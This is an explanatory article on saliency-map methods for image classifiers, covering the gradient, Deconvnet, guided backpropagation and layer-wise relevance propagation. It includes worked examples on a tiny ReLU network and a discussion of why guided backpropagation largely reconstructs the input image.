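# Modified backpropagation methods for explaining image classifiers: LRP, Deep Taylor decomposition, Deconvnet, guided backpropagation, excitation backpropagation and PatternAttribution

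## Saliency maps, ReLU layers and three choices on the way back

A saliency map is an image that shows a method's estimate of how much each pixel of a picture matters for one output of an image classifier. It is usually a heatmap laid over the original picture. If a network labels a photograph "bedroom" and the map is bright over the bed, most readers will conclude that the network relied on the bed. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *Explainable Deep Learning* and warn that practitioners can read the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it. How people read these maps can matter in medicine, for example. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, mention researchers who used such maps to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

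The most direct way to make a map is to cover part of the picture, run the network again and record how far the output moves. Each covered patch needs a new run, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this can take hours for a single image. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a network trains, needs only one pass forward and one pass back. A modified backpropagation method keeps the backward pass but sends the score through the layers by a rule other than the ordinary gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor decomposition, Deconvnet, guided backpropagation, excitation backpropagation and PatternAttribution are all methods of this kind. Their rules are easiest to understand by comparing them with the gradient.

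### From pixels to a logit

These classifiers are stacks of layers. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, usually with a constant called a bias. A convolution is a linear layer whose weights repeat across the image. Rectified linear units, or ReLUs, sit between linear layers and compute max(0, *z*), so a positive input passes unchanged and anything else becomes zero. A ReLU is inactive for a given image if its input is zero or negative. The last linear layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

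Explanation methods generally start from the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) give a reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they discuss the related task of generating an image that maximises a class's score. The probability of a class can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. The logit also has a drawback. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that a pixel that raises every logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A map for one logit will still give that pixel credit.

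A network with two pixels, three ReLU units and no biases is small enough to work through by hand. The pixel values are *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 1.

| Unit | Weights from (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Input | Output | Weight to the logit | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 |

A unit's contribution to a unit in the next layer is its activation times the weight that connects them. Unit 1 contributes 4, unit 2 contributes 0 and unit 3 contributes −3, so the logit is 4 + 0 − 3 = 1. Unit 2 has a positive weight and would raise the logit if it were active, but it is inactive for this input.

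### The ordinary gradient and the forward mask

Simonyan and colleagues start with the case where a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. Near any given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum whose weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. Their saliency map takes the absolute value of each derivative and, for a colour image, the largest value across the colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore change the score a lot.

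Backpropagation computes these derivatives from the output down. It starts with the value 1 at the logit. At a linear layer, each unit below collects the signal from every unit it feeds, multiplied by the connecting weight. At a ReLU the slope is 1 if the unit was active and 0 if it was not, so the returning signal either passes unchanged or stops. This is the forward mask: nothing passes back through a unit that was inactive in the forward pass. The sign of the returning signal plays no part in it. In the notation of Sixt and colleagues, lightly adapted, the whole computation is a chain of matrices,

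$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = W_1^{T} M_1\, W_2^{T} M_2 \cdots W_L^{T} M_L\, v ,$$

where *W* holds the weights of a layer, *v* holds the weights from the last ReLU layer to the logit, and each *M* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small region, fit the same scheme, because the signal returns only to the position that held the maximum.

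In the small network, the signal arriving at the three units is (4, 2, −1). The forward mask sets the 2 at unit 2 to zero, leaving (4, 0, −1). Multiplying back through the first-layer weights gives 4 × (1, −1) − 1 × (1, 1) = (3, −5). A slight increase in *x*₁ therefore raises the logit by three times as much, and a slight increase in *x*₂ lowers it by five times as much.

### Gradient times input

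Multiplying each derivative by the value of its pixel gives a second quantity, gradient times input. For the small network it is (2 × 3, 1 × −5) = (6, −5), and the two numbers add up to the logit, 1.

Once the input fixes which units are active, every ReLU acts as multiplication by 1 or 0, and a network without biases becomes a chain of matrices applied to the pixels. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) write the network in this form in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. For each logit, the chain multiplies out to a single row of weights, which is the gradient. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and summing the products therefore returns the logit. In a network with biases, the sum generally differs from the logit by the amount the biases added along the active paths.

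The gradient and gradient times input measure different things, as Ancona and colleagues illustrate with an investment example. A model predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 dollars into the second, for a predicted total of 115,000 dollars. The gradient, (1.05, 10), shows that an extra dollar would add more in the second investment. Gradient times input, (105,000, 10,000), shows that most of the predicted capital comes from the first. The two quantities also rank the inputs in opposite orders in the small network, where *x*₂ has the larger gradient in absolute value and *x*₁ has the larger product.

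Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In a network with ReLUs, the estimate can be far off for a single pixel. For *x*₁ the estimate is a drop of 6 in the logit, but setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the logit by only 2, from 1 to −1. As *x*₁ goes from 2 to 1, the logit drops by 3, as the gradient predicts, and unit 1 then becomes inactive. As *x*₁ goes from 1 to 0, only unit 3 responds, and because its weight to the logit is negative, the logit rises by 1. No unit switches on or off as *x*₂ goes to zero, so the estimate for *x*₂ is exact, and the logit rises by 5, from 1 to 6.

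The forward mask has a related weakness, because an inactive unit can carry information that the gradient discards. Shrikumar and colleagues construct a network whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. With the inputs at −1, the ReLU unit before the output is inactive, so both gradients and both gradient-times-input products are zero, even though moving the inputs from 0 to −1 lowered the output.

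### Three choices

Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) conclude in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that backward methods of this kind differ mainly in how they pass a score through ReLU layers and convolutional layers. Three choices account for most of that difference among the six methods.

One choice is whether to pass the signal back through a unit that was inactive in the forward pass. The gradient blocks the signal there. A rule can also ignore the forward pass and let the signal through, in which case unit 2 in the small network would send its 2 back to *x*₁ along a weight of −1. With nothing else changed, the result for *x*₁ would be 1 instead of 3, even though unit 2 contributed nothing to the logit. Some rules need no explicit mask because they distribute relevance (the score a method assigns to a unit or pixel on the way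 back) in proportion to contributions, and an inactive unit contributes zero.

The gradient passes on a negative returning signal, such as the −1 that reaches unit 3, like any other number, whereas backward rectification sets it to zero. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They rectify because a negative signal marks a unit that lowers the activation they want to visualise, and they acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient, calling it an "imputed" one. Rectification also loses real information, because pictures can contain evidence against a class. Ancona and colleagues found that removing such evidence made the target output rise, as removing *x*₂ does in the small network.

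The last choice is how to treat negative contributions, which is easy to confuse with backward rectification. The signal returning to unit 1 is 4, which is positive, so backward rectification doesn't change it. But pixel *x*₁ contributes 2 to the unit's input and pixel *x*₂ contributes −1, for a total of 1. A rule that distributes the unit's relevance in proportion to all contributions gives *x*₁ twice that relevance and *x*₂ −1 times it. A rule that counts only positive contributions gives all the relevance to *x*₁ and none to *x*₂.

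Negative activations complicate this choice at the bottom of the network. ReLU outputs are never negative, but pixel values often are, because researchers commonly subtract an average from the images before training. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, trained on zero-centred data. A negative pixel with a negative weight makes a positive contribution, so selecting positive weights and selecting positive contributions can give different results at the pixels, although they are equivalent in the upper layers.

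PatternAttribution does not fit entirely within these choices, because it also multiplies each weight by a second number estimated from the data.

### Four meanings of a sensible map

With several rules available, one would like to know which gives sensible maps. People have meant at least four things by that.

People may judge a saliency map by how recognisable it looks. Grün and colleagues compared methods this way on VGG-16, a standard network, and found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures. Much of the early work also judged maps by eye, but Ancona and colleagues argue that this favours methods whose maps match what a person expects over methods that follow the network more closely. It can also reward a map for looking clear rather than for explaining the classifier. Ancona and colleagues note that multiplying by the input often sharpens a map, and that it is unclear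 how much of the sharpness comes from the original image. An edge detector can produce images that resemble saliency maps without using a classifier, an observation that Zheng and colleagues cite from Adebayo and colleagues, whose tests made it well known.

They may also mean that the map depends on the model and the class. Replacing a network's trained weights with random ones changes its decisions drastically, so a map that explained the old decisions should change too. Likewise, the maps for "cat" and "dog" should differ on the same photograph. This looks like a minimum requirement, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as one, arguing that a map largely insensitive to the model's parameters cannot by itself support strong claims about that model's reasoning. Meeting it proves little, however, because a map of random noise generated anew each time would also change.

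A third meaning is that the map lies on the object. Researchers measure this against an outline or box drawn by a person, for instance by checking whether the brightest pixel falls inside it. But a classifier may not be using the object. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a brain tumour dataset where researchers had earlier predicted the type of tumour from information outside it. A classifier trained on such data might rely on that information, so a map spread over the rest of the scan could be right and one confined to the tumour wrong.

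Finally, people may mean that the map marks the pixels whose removal changes the output. Researchers usually call this faithfulness, and it comes closest to the claim about the bed. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of mammography classifiers, separates it from the previous meaning with two tests. One removes the most salient pixels first, repeats the process with the least salient first, and compares how much the score falls. The other fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue to check whether the classifier was using it.

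According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), however, the results of removing parts of an image depend on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether one tracks the predicted class or the true one. The results also depend on how many pixels are removed. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps for a handwritten zero, one made by deleting pixels one at a time and the other by integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient as the picture fades in from a blank. Deleting the top pixels of the one-at-a-time map moved the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect.

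The modified backpropagation methods rank differently depending on which of these meanings is used. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred parts of the picture and tracked the network's output, and found that guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP outperformed the plain gradient and gradient times input. When they randomised the network's weights instead, guided backpropagation did worse than both gradient methods.

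## Deconvnet and guided backpropagation

Deconvnet is the oldest of the six methods, and researchers first used it to look at features inside a network, not to explain a classification. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position in the picture. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so one can display them as small images. Filters in higher layers act on the outputs of other filters, so their weights are hard to interpret. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used Deconvnet to project a single activation in such a layer back to the pixels, to see which pattern in the picture had caused it.

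A year later, researchers introduced guided backpropagation after building a network on which Deconvnet failed. It adds one condition to the Deconvnet rule and usually produces sharper maps. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued that both methods give clear pictures because they partly reconstruct the input image, and that the class has very little influence on the result.

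### Projecting one activation back to the pixels

Deconvnet is short for deconvolutional network. These networks were first used to learn features from unlabelled images, but Zeiler and Fergus use one to study a trained classifier, without training the deconvnet itself. They run an image through the classifier, set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one they want to examine, and pass the result down through reversed versions of the layers below. The reversal has three steps, which they repeat until they reach the pixels.

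Max-pooling cannot be undone from its output alone, so Zeiler and Fergus record the position of each maximum during the forward pass and call these records switches. During the backward pass, the unpooling step puts each value back in its recorded position and sets the rest of the pooling region to zero.

The deconvnet then applies a ReLU to the backward signal. Zeiler and Fergus reason that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of one shouldn't be negative either. Their argument is about what a reconstruction should look like, not which units matter for a class. They don't apply the forward ReLU mask, so a unit that was inactive for the image can still receive a signal and pass it on.

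Deconvnet's last step, filtering, applies the transposed filters, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. The gradient treats convolutions and max-pooling layers the same way as Deconvnet, and the two methods differ almost only in how they treat ReLUs. Simonyan and colleagues were the first to connect them.

Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations of a feature map in a set of validation images and projected each one separately. In their network, the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The nine image patches for one fifth-layer feature map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to grass in the background. They also found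 artefacts in the first two layers of AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and traced them to its coarse first layer. When they used smaller filters and steps in that layer, the share of validation images whose true class was missing from the network's top five predictions fell from 18.2% to 16.5%.

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test pictures. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, activity in the feature map dropped sharply. The pictures also show that a projected feature does not by itself explain the classifier's output. In one, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to text on the side of a car, but covering the wheel affected the classification most. In another, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

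### The small network and the missing picture

The signal arriving at the small network's three hidden units is (4, 2, −1). Deconvnet sets the −1 to zero, which leaves (4, 2, 0). Passing this back through the first-layer weights gives 4 × (1, −1) + 2 × (−1, 0) = (2, −4), whereas the gradient was (3, −5). Unit 2 shifts the value for *x*₁ even though it contributed nothing to the logit, while unit 3 has no effect on the map even though it lowered the logit by 3.

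This calculation doesn't use the pixel values. The small network has no max-pooling, so there are no switches to record, and Deconvnet returns (2, −4) for every picture. In a larger network of this kind, the picture can influence the map only through the switches. An experiment in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), also by Zeiler and Fergus, illustrates their importance. A Deconvnet reconstruction contained many of the input image's edges when the network used max-pooling, but had no discernible structure when it used average pooling, which has no maximum to record.

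### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg and colleagues ran into this problem because they had removed max-pooling to find out which parts of a convolutional network are necessary. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution that moves two positions at a time, which shrinks the grid in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures, the error of their best design fell from 9.74% with pooling to 9.08% without it.

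Without switches, a Deconvnet uses no information from a particular image, so it should show what a filter has learned in general. It did so for the first three layers of the network used by Springenberg and colleagues, but in higher layers it produced no sharp or recognisable structure. They explain that higher layers learn more invariant features. No single image represents a unit that responds to many different arrangements of pixels, so one must choose an image and ask what the unit responded to in it.

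Without switches, the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs can supply that information. Guided backpropagation therefore combines the forward mask of the gradient with the backward rectification of Deconvnet. For a ReLU with forward input *z* and backward signal *r*, the three rules are as follows.

| Rule | Signal passed on at a ReLU | Hidden layer of the small network | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
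| Gradient | *r* if *z* > 0, otherwise 0 | (4, 0, −1) | (3, −5) |
| Deconvnet | *r* if *r* > 0, otherwise 0 | (4, 2, 0) | (2, −4) |
| Guided backpropagation | *r* if *z* > 0 and *r* > 0, otherwise 0 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, −4) |

In the small network only unit 1 passes both conditions, so the map is 4 × (1, −1) = (4, −4). The value for *x*₂ is negative because the method rectifies only at the ReLUs, and the signal then passes through one more set of weights before it reaches the pixels. Multiplying the map by the pixel values gives 8 and −4, which add up to 4, the contribution of unit 1 to the logit. The logit is 1 because unit 3 contributes −3, which the map omits. In a network without ReLUs the two conditions would never apply, so all three rules would give the gradient, which according to Sixt and colleagues is a wrong explanation of a linear model when the input contains noise.

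To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides of two in their trained ImageNet network with max-pooling, which provided switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without the switches, but Deconvnet failed completely without them. The comparison might have been unfair to Deconvnet because the network had not been trained with max-pooling, so they repeated it on Caffenet, a standard network that had. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner images. They judged the results by eye on a few images.

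The method is still used, including on data other than photographs. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) applies the same rule to recordings of the heart's electrical activity, where the map marks stretches of the signal instead of pixels.

### How much depends on the chosen unit

Zeiler and Fergus interpreted each projection as a picture of what one unit detects. If that is right, starting from a different unit should change the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on AlexNet in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They ran one photograph forward, stored the switches and the ReLU masks, and then started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, especially when the starting layer was deep.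 This held for Deconvnet, for the guided backpropagation rule (which they call DeSaliNet) and, judging by eye, for the gradient.

The result weakens the earlier evidence for Deconvnet. Zeiler and Fergus chose pictures that strongly activated the unit, so a reconstruction of the picture would tend to show the right pattern even if the backward pass did not depend on the unit. Their grey-square check has a similar weakness. A unit in a middle layer receives input from only a limited window of the picture, and Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that this window determines the extent of a projection, whatever the network has learned. A projection will therefore fall in the right area.

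Mahendran and Vedaldi also built eight versions of the backward pass by switching the forward mask, the backward rectification and the max-pooling positions on and off independently. Only versions with backward rectification recovered the edges of objects. The forward mask made the result considerably sharper, and the pooling positions helped slightly. With the forward mask and backward rectification but no pooling positions, the picture was arguably crisper than an ordinary Deconvnet picture, which agrees with what Springenberg and colleagues saw.

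The pooling positions carry more information about the photograph than the ReLU masks do, although they add less to a map's sharpness. In another test, Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the classifier's output, with the positions, the masks or both as extra input. The reconstruction error with both was 15% lower than with positions alone and 46% lower than with masks alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare the positions and masks to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase determines where the waves sit, and the amplitude determines how strong they are. An image still shows its edges when its amplitudes are scrambled but its phase is intact.

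### Why guided backpropagation returns the picture

Nie and colleagues explain these observations mathematically. A unit is active when the weighted sum of the pixels is positive, which means that its weights point roughly in the same direction as the picture. In the small network, units 1 and 3, with weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), are active for the picture (2, 1), while unit 2, with weights (−1, 0), points away from it. The forward mask removes the units that point away, and backward rectification ensures that the remaining units enter the map with positive signs. The map is therefore a sum of weight vectors that all point roughly towards the picture. With two or three units, this sum can still be far from the picture, but with many units pointing in all directions, the parts of their weights perpendicular to the picture cancel and the sum resembles the picture.

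To make this precise, Nie and colleagues analyse a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. They call it a three-layer network because they count the input. Every weight is an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *c*, so the network has learned nothing. The convolution applies *N* filters to overlapping patches of the picture. Write *y*⁽ʲ⁾ for patch *j*, *w*⁽ⁱ⁾ for filter *i*, and *V* for the weight that connects filter *i* at patch *j* to the logit of class *k*. The map for that class is

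$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{j} D_j^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(V_{ij,k})\, \tilde w^{(i,j)} .$$

Here *D*ⱼᵀ puts a patch-sized result back in its place in the picture, and *Z*ₖ only rescales the map for display. The three methods differ in *h* and *w̃*. The function *h*(*V*) is *V* for the gradient and max(*V*, 0) for Deconvnet and guided backpropagation. The vector *w̃* is the whole filter for Deconvnet. For the gradient and guided backpropagation, it is the filter if the filter was active on that patch and zero otherwise.

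When *N* is large, the average over filters is close to its expected value. The weights *V* and *w* are independent, so the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, which can be computed separately.

For guided backpropagation, the expected value of max(*V*, 0) is *c*/√(2π), a positive number. The active filters have an average too. In any direction sideways to the patch, a random filter is as likely to point one way as the other, and those parts average to zero. Along the patch they don't, because the mask has removed every filter that points away from it. What remains is

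$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde w^{(i,j)}\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y^{(j)}}{\lVert y^{(j)}\rVert} .$$

Each patch thus yields a copy of itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the overlapping copies add up to approximately the original image. The map is the same for the logit of every class *k*.

With the gradient, positive and negative values of *V* cancel, so the expected value is zero and only random fluctuation is left. With Deconvnet, the values of *V* are all positive or zero, but without the forward mask the filters average to zero, so this map is also noise.

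| Rule | Average signal reaching a filter | Average of the filters used | Map in a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | zero | along the patch | noise |
| Deconvnet | positive | zero | noise |
| Guided backpropagation | positive | along the patch | approximately the picture |

The result is approximate partly because the number of filters is finite and partly because the derivation divides each patch by its own length. The derivation therefore yields the original image only if all patches have the same length, an assumption that Nie and colleagues state in their appendix. Photographs do not satisfy this assumption, so faint patches come out stronger relative to vivid ones than they were in the original. This changes the contrast but adds no information about the class.

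### Small filters

The number of filters needed for the argument depends on their size. Nie and colleagues give an upper bound that grows as *p*/*ε*², where *p* is the number of weights in a filter and *ε* is the acceptable error in the average filter. A 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels has 27 weights. For an error below 0.1, the formula gives 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters, ignoring some factors that the bound omits. Nie and colleagues put the requirement on the order of a thousand. If every unit were instead connected to every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour picture, *p* would be 150,528 and the formula would give about 15 million units.

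Their experiments with random networks follow this pattern. With a photograph of a tabby cat and a convolutional layer of 256 filters of size 7 × 7 × 3, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while Deconvnet and the gradient produced noise. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three produced noise. They then shrank the picture to 64 × 64 to try many more hidden units, but even 70,000 gave a worse result than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

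The bound is generous. For 7 × 7 × 3 filters it is nearly 15,000, but 256 were enough for a person to recognise the cat.

### Max-pooling and deeper networks

The theorem seems to show that Deconvnet does not copy the picture, but only in networks without max-pooling. Max-pooling records the position of the largest value in each region, and that value is positive unless every unit in the region was inactive. A recorded position therefore nearly always belongs to an active unit, so sending the signal only to recorded positions has much the same effect as a forward mask. With max-pooling, Deconvnet then satisfies both conditions of guided backpropagation.

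Altering the small network shows this. Suppose a pooling layer takes the larger output of units 1 and 2 and passes it to the logit with a weight of 4. Unit 1 has the larger output, so the backward pass sends the 4 to unit 1 and nothing to unit 2. Deconvnet now gives (4, −4), the same as guided backpropagation.

The match is imperfect in large networks. An active unit that was not the maximum receives no signal, and a region where every unit was inactive still has a recorded position. Adding filters doesn't remove this error, although it does for guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues suggest that the error may cause the texture-like patterns often seen in Deconvnet maps. When they added a max-pooling layer to their random network, the Deconvnet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the other two maps looked broadly the same as before.

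In a deeper network, the signal reaches the first layer through other layers instead of directly from the logit. Nie and colleagues show that if all the weights are random, the entries of this signal are also approximately independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, so the argument for one layer carries over. In a randomly initialised VGG-16, both guided backpropagation and Deconvnet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph, while the gradient produced noise. The independence is the weakest part of the argument, and Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a different argument for the deeper layers when they later extended the theorem to other rules and other kinds of random weights.

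### Trained weights

The theorem does not apply directly to trained filters, because they do not point in all directions. Nie and colleagues give a less formal explanation for these.

The first concerns what the filters do not detect. Filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly detect edges, and a patch without edges activates few of them, so the forward mask blocks it. Higher layers block more patterns. The resulting map is a partial copy of the image, without the parts that the convolutional layers do not respond to.

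The other part is meant to explain why this partial copy is the same for every class. In VGG-16, the convolutional layers feed a fully connected layer of several thousand units, and each logit sends its signal back through those units. Nie and colleagues compared the incoming weights of two randomly chosen units in this layer and found that their histograms were nearly identical narrow bell curves. They infer that all the units in the layer would send back almost the same image. Under backward rectification, the image for each class is a mixture of these images with only positive or zero weights, so it is nearly the same for every class.

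This inference is weaker than the theorem. Two units can have identical histograms and still attach their large weights to different features. Concluding that they send back similar images also requires assuming that the differences average out during the backward pass, as they do in a random network. The evidence that this happens in practice comes from the experiments.

In one of these, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left all later layers random. As they loaded more of the convolutional layers, the guided backpropagation map lost more of the background. Once they had reached the fifth convolutional block, loading the rest made almost no difference, even though the final fully connected layers combine the network's features into class scores. They also randomised single layers of a fully trained network. A random first layer blurred the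 map, a random layer in the third block brought back much of the background, and a random layer in the fifth block left the map clean. Adebayo and colleagues reported the same kind of insensitivity in their better-known randomisation tests, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts.

Nie and colleagues also compared guided backpropagation maps with the output of a simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The two looked much alike at first glance, but guided backpropagation had removed some of the background and the edge detector had not. Their evidence supports the conclusion that the maps give little information about why the network chose one class over another. They go further and conclude that guided backpropagation and Deconvnet are in principle "unrelated to the decision-making of neural networks". That is too strong for a trained network,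 because which parts of a picture survive in the map depends on the trained convolutional layers, and the classifier can use only what those layers pass on.

### Changing the class

The most direct test of that conclusion is to compute the map for a different class. Nie and colleagues gave a trained VGG-16 the photograph of the tabby cat and computed maps for the highest logit and for several others picked at random. The gradient map changed greatly from one logit to the next, while the guided backpropagation and Deconvnet maps stayed almost the same.

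They measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet images. For each image they chose two logits at random, computed a map for each, scaled the maps and took the Euclidean distance between them. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or Deconvnet. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for Deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

Noise would also produce a large distance, so the gradient's large distance is not evidence in its favour. The gradient also had the largest distance in a randomly initialised VGG-16, where the classes mean nothing.

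Measuring pixel by pixel may also explain why this result differs from that of Mahendran and Vedaldi, who judged by eye that AlexNet's gradient maps hardly changed with the chosen unit. A gradient map looks like a diffuse cloud over the main object. If the cloud stays in place while its individual values change completely, a viewer would miss the change, but it would show up in a pixel-wise distance.

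Nie and colleagues also changed the predicted class by altering the image instead of selecting a different class to explain. They altered a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. The photograph looked the same to a person, but VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. A map that explains the decision should change, because the winning class and the pattern of active units have both changed, while a map that mostly copies the picture should stay the same. The gradient map changed significantly, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps remained almost unchanged.

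This is a single photograph, and the gradient's noisy map would probably change under any disturbance. The result for guided backpropagation and Deconvnet is harder to dismiss, because no one could tell from their maps of the two photographs alone that the network had changed its answer from an animal to a hat.

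## Layer-wise relevance propagation

For the small network, the guided backpropagation map multiplied by the pixel values added up to 4, although the logit was 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is designed to avoid such mismatches. It treats the logit as a fixed amount of relevance and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer. It then divides each unit's portion among the units in the layer below, and repeats this until all the relevance lies on the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method for neural networks and for bag-of-words classifiers, older image classifiers that count how often certain local patterns occur.

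Bach and colleagues intend a pixel's relevance to be positive if the pixel is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. They illustrated this with a bag-of-words classifier that detects polygons in pictures that may also contain circles. Pixels near polygons received positive relevance, pixels near circles received weakly negative relevance, and empty regions scored close to zero. This was an easy test, because they computed a separate map for each of many overlapping tiles and averaged the results, and the tiling alone would help to separate shapes that lie far apart.

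### Conservation

LRP requires the relevance in every layer to add up to the same total as the output:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{j} R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{p} R_p^{(1)} .$$

Here *R* is the relevance of a unit, *l* indexes the layers, and *p* indexes the pixels. This property is called conservation. Bach and colleagues also impose it on each unit, so the portions a unit passes down must add up to the relevance it received.

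Conservation alone does not determine the propagation rule. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, not a single algorithm, and give an example of a rule that conserves relevance but misleads. It divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the small network, the contributions to the logit are (4, 0, −3), so this rule would split the logit of 1 into (4/7, 0, 3/7), giving unit 3 positive relevance even though it lowered the logit by 3.

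*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves a more general result with the same limitation. Once the proportions in which each unit divides its relevance are chosen, exactly one conserving flow matches them. The theorem does not determine those proportions or guarantee that the map is faithful to the classifier.

### The z-rule

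The simplest choice is to divide relevance in proportion to contributions. Write *a*ᵢ for the activation of unit *i* (or the value of pixel *i*), *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ for its contribution to unit *j*, and *z*ⱼ for the total input of unit *j*, including its bias if it has one. The z-rule, also known as LRP-0, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

In the small network, the logit of 1 is the sum of the contributions 4, 0 and −3, so the hidden units receive relevance (4, 0, −3). The input of unit 1 is 1, the sum of 2 from *x*₁ and −1 from *x*₂, so its relevance of 4 becomes 8 for *x*₁ and −4 for *x*₂. The input of unit 3 is 3, the sum of 2 from *x*₁ and 1 from *x*₂, so its relevance of −3 becomes −2 for *x*₁ and −1 for *x*₂. The total relevance of the pixels is (6, −5), which adds up to the logit of 1.

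A contribution that opposes a unit's total input receives relevance of the opposite sign to the unit's relevance. Both positive and negative relevance can reach the input layer, and the sign can reverse more than once along the way.

The formula needs no forward mask because an inactive unit, such as unit 2, contributes nothing and so receives no relevance to pass on. Rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately need no mask for the same reason.

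### Why the z-rule equals gradient times input

The pixel relevance (6, −5) equals gradient times input for the same network. Ancona and colleagues note that Shrikumar and colleagues had already proved this equality for ReLU networks. The proof starts at the logit and goes down through the network, showing that every unit's relevance is its activation times the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation, or *R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*g*ᵢ.

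At the logit this is true, because the relevance is the logit itself and the derivative is 1. Suppose it is true for every unit *j* in some layer, so that *R*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ*g*ⱼ. If unit *j* is active, its output equals its input, *a*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ, and therefore *R*ⱼ/*z*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ. If it is inactive, *R*ⱼ is zero and the unit passes nothing down. For a unit *i* in the layer below, this gives

$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} a_i w_{ij}\,\frac{R_j}{z_j} = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i g_i .$$

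The last step is ordinary backpropagation, where the mask from the forward pass keeps only the active units. Repeating the argument down to the pixels, where *a*ᵢ is the pixel value, gives gradient times input. Gibaru and Nyiri extend the equality to networks with max-pooling, where the unit with the largest activation receives all the relevance.

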